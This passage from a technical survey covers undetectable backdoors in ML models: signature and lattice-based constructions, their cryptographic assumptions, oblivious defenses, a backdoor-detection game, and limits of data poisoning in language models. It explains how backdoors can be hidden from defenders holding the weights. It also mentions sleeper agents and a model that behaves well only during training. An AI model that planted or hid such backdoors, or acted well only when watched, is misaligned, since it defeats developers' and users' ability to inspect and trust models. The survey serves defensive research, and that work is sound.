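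The black-box result uses digital signatures. Anyone can use a public key to check a message's signature, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce one. The attacker builds a check into the model that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model answers them normally. When the attacker inserts one, the check determines the output.

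A backdoor triggered by a digital signature can be added to any classifier. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to notice any difference from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

A defender who has the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. But even this defender can't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion fails no matter how good the search is. A scanner that looks for unusual structure in the weights could still detect the backdoor.

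Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that computes the same function, has one more layer, and has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. But a user who tried to fine-tune the network for a new task would notice that it learned nothing.

### Hiding from a defender who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. One of these networks computes

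h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, which flips the sign of the classifier's output.

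The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so an activation filter has no poisoned examples to separate from clean ones. To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to notice that the gᵢ line up in one unknown direction among very many. This problem, continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar backdoor for neural networks with a different activation function relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

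A backdoor hidden this well has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and recover k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little that other people couldn't get.

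Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, under these conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. Without the vector, finding such pairs is provably infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The honest and backdoored networks are so close statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. But the attacker can only make the model treat two different inputs almost alike, not choose an arbitrary output, so this isn't quite a backdoor in the usual sense.

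Most real models satisfy neither set of conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which tells the detector how clean weights are distributed. A pretrained model's weights follow no such known distribution. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to more realistic image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this recent work relies on different assumptions and on computational or experimental evidence of undetectability.

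### The assumptions after 2026

These proofs depend on their assumptions, and some related assumptions turned out to be false in 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis that October. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

The backdoor proofs make a weaker assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the cryptography. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is subexponential, but for n = 10,000 it takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps.

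Two papers on lattice problems show the same gap. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT apply a theorem from the work on the hypothesis to structured lattice problems. The resulting attack is subexponential under certain conditions, but it would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical sizes. In September, before the refutation, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave an algorithm for some versions of unstructured learning with errors (LWE). Its running time of 2^Θ(n / ln ln n) is only slightly better than exponential.

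In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that is much faster in theory, running in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that two widely used problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Both use structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure.

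The 2022 backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which lack this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. So the lattice assumption behind the backdoor still stands, though there is less reason for confidence in it than before. The signature backdoor is safer because it doesn't depend on lattices, and if someone breaks one signature scheme, the attacker can use another.

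### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still treat every model as if it had one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

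C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

The u cancels out, since (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Even if P is wrong on the sum the user wants, the three calls involve random numbers and are all correct at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To check the answer at an input x\*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x\*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two outputs to predict the output at x\*. The defender repeats this and takes the median prediction. The defender chooses the points so that each one alone looks like an ordinary random input. The queries therefore rarely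 fall in the region around x\*, and an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model there. Randomized smoothing, a common defense that averages outputs at points near x\*, doesn't have this advantage.

The method needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. But the model must be very accurate. For a final error of at most 1 with 1,000 features, its answers must be within 0.00005 of a linear function on most inputs. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region with no dents or holes.

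Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They use the suspect model only to find which patterns in the input matter, then use trusted examples to measure each pattern's weight. The attacker can't influence either result, so the model built from them is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

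A defender can check the model's average accuracy on a sample. The only security assumption is about the correct answers, which must have a simple mathematical structure, and the paper offers no such structure for open-ended text. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

### Detection as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives. Their game has these steps:

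1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs 𝒟 and an original function f from a class of functions F. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from 𝒟.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class, with Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from 𝒟, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and x\*, and must tell which.

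The defender sees a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from 𝒟, labeled by that function. The trigger in step 2 must be random because attackers who chose their own could too easily make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, so that nobody could tell which was which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

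VC(F), the VC dimension of the class F, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. Detection is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). The defender does better when the backdoor affects fewer inputs because, in a class of limited flexibility, a function that changes its answer on almost nothing except x\* must be unusual.

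The defender can exploit this by learning a replacement from about 1/(5ε) examples labeled by the suspect function. If ε is one in a million, that is 200,000 examples, and the chance that any of them has been altered is at most one in five. The defender compares the replacement's answer on the suspicious input with the original answer, repeats this with new examples, and takes a vote. A large neural network has an enormous VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect extremely few inputs.

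A defender with limited time can do the same whenever a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, but learning isn't always necessary. In a decision tree of limited size with evenly distributed inputs, a rare trigger has to lead to an unusually deep branch, so the defender only needs to check how deep the input's branch is.

The negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out any efficient computation. It assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same size and behavior was scrambled. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version contains a damaged key that works on every input except the trigger, x\*, for which it stores the wrong answer. After obfuscation, no polynomial-time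 defender can spot the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with the undamaged key could spot it easily, so records of how a model was built can matter as much as the model itself.

The positive results assume a random trigger, but real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the results don't carry over directly. Christiano and colleagues see the same problem in the case that motivated their work, where a model learns by itself to behave well only during training, because nothing makes that model's trigger random.

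### Language models and poisoned data

A 2024 construction also uses obfuscation to give language models a white-box undetectable backdoor, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. Even the models without the backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't. Another 2024 construction, by Draguns and colleagues, writes cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, so that even a defender who has the weights can't activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability. A defender might therefore detect that something is wrong with the model without being able to activate the backdoor.

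Both attackers design part of the model by hand. An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on training to install the rule, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what they can hide. Let S be a set of inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, and let B report whether the backdoor activates. After training, the model itself recognizes triggers:

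h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good recognizer of the trigger. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the training data either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers and the attacker kept part of the rule secret. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction separated triggers from non-triggers, with 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

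| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position holds a large number | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With secret weights on all 16 numbers, the attacker's models partly memorized their training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones. No rule in these tests worked for the attacker without the defender also being able to find it.

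However, the theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which most defenders lack. Kaneko also tried using inputs found with PICCOLO's trigger search and labeled by the backdoored model's own responses. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear, this worked well for one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one. It also assumes that the attacker trains on the same kind of triggers they later use, so it doesn't cover Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks on image filters, in which the attacker trained on weak triggers and later used stronger ones.

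Theory therefore rules out a universal backdoor detector, but only under certain assumptions. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can detect every backdoor from queries alone. If the lattice or planted-clique assumption holds, inspecting the weights doesn't help either, at least for the random-feature networks in the 2022 proofs. These results describe the best-hidden backdoor an attacker could build rather than the typical one. A scanner that misses every cryptographic backdoor can still catch sleeper agents that have memorized their poisoned examples, or edits like Lazarus that leave unusual weights.

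The white-box proofs also assume that the attacker controls at least the random numbers used in training. A developer who trains in-house can rule out that attack by generating those numbers, but the training data could still be poisoned. Someone who downloads a finished model can't check how its maker chose the numbers, and a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor.
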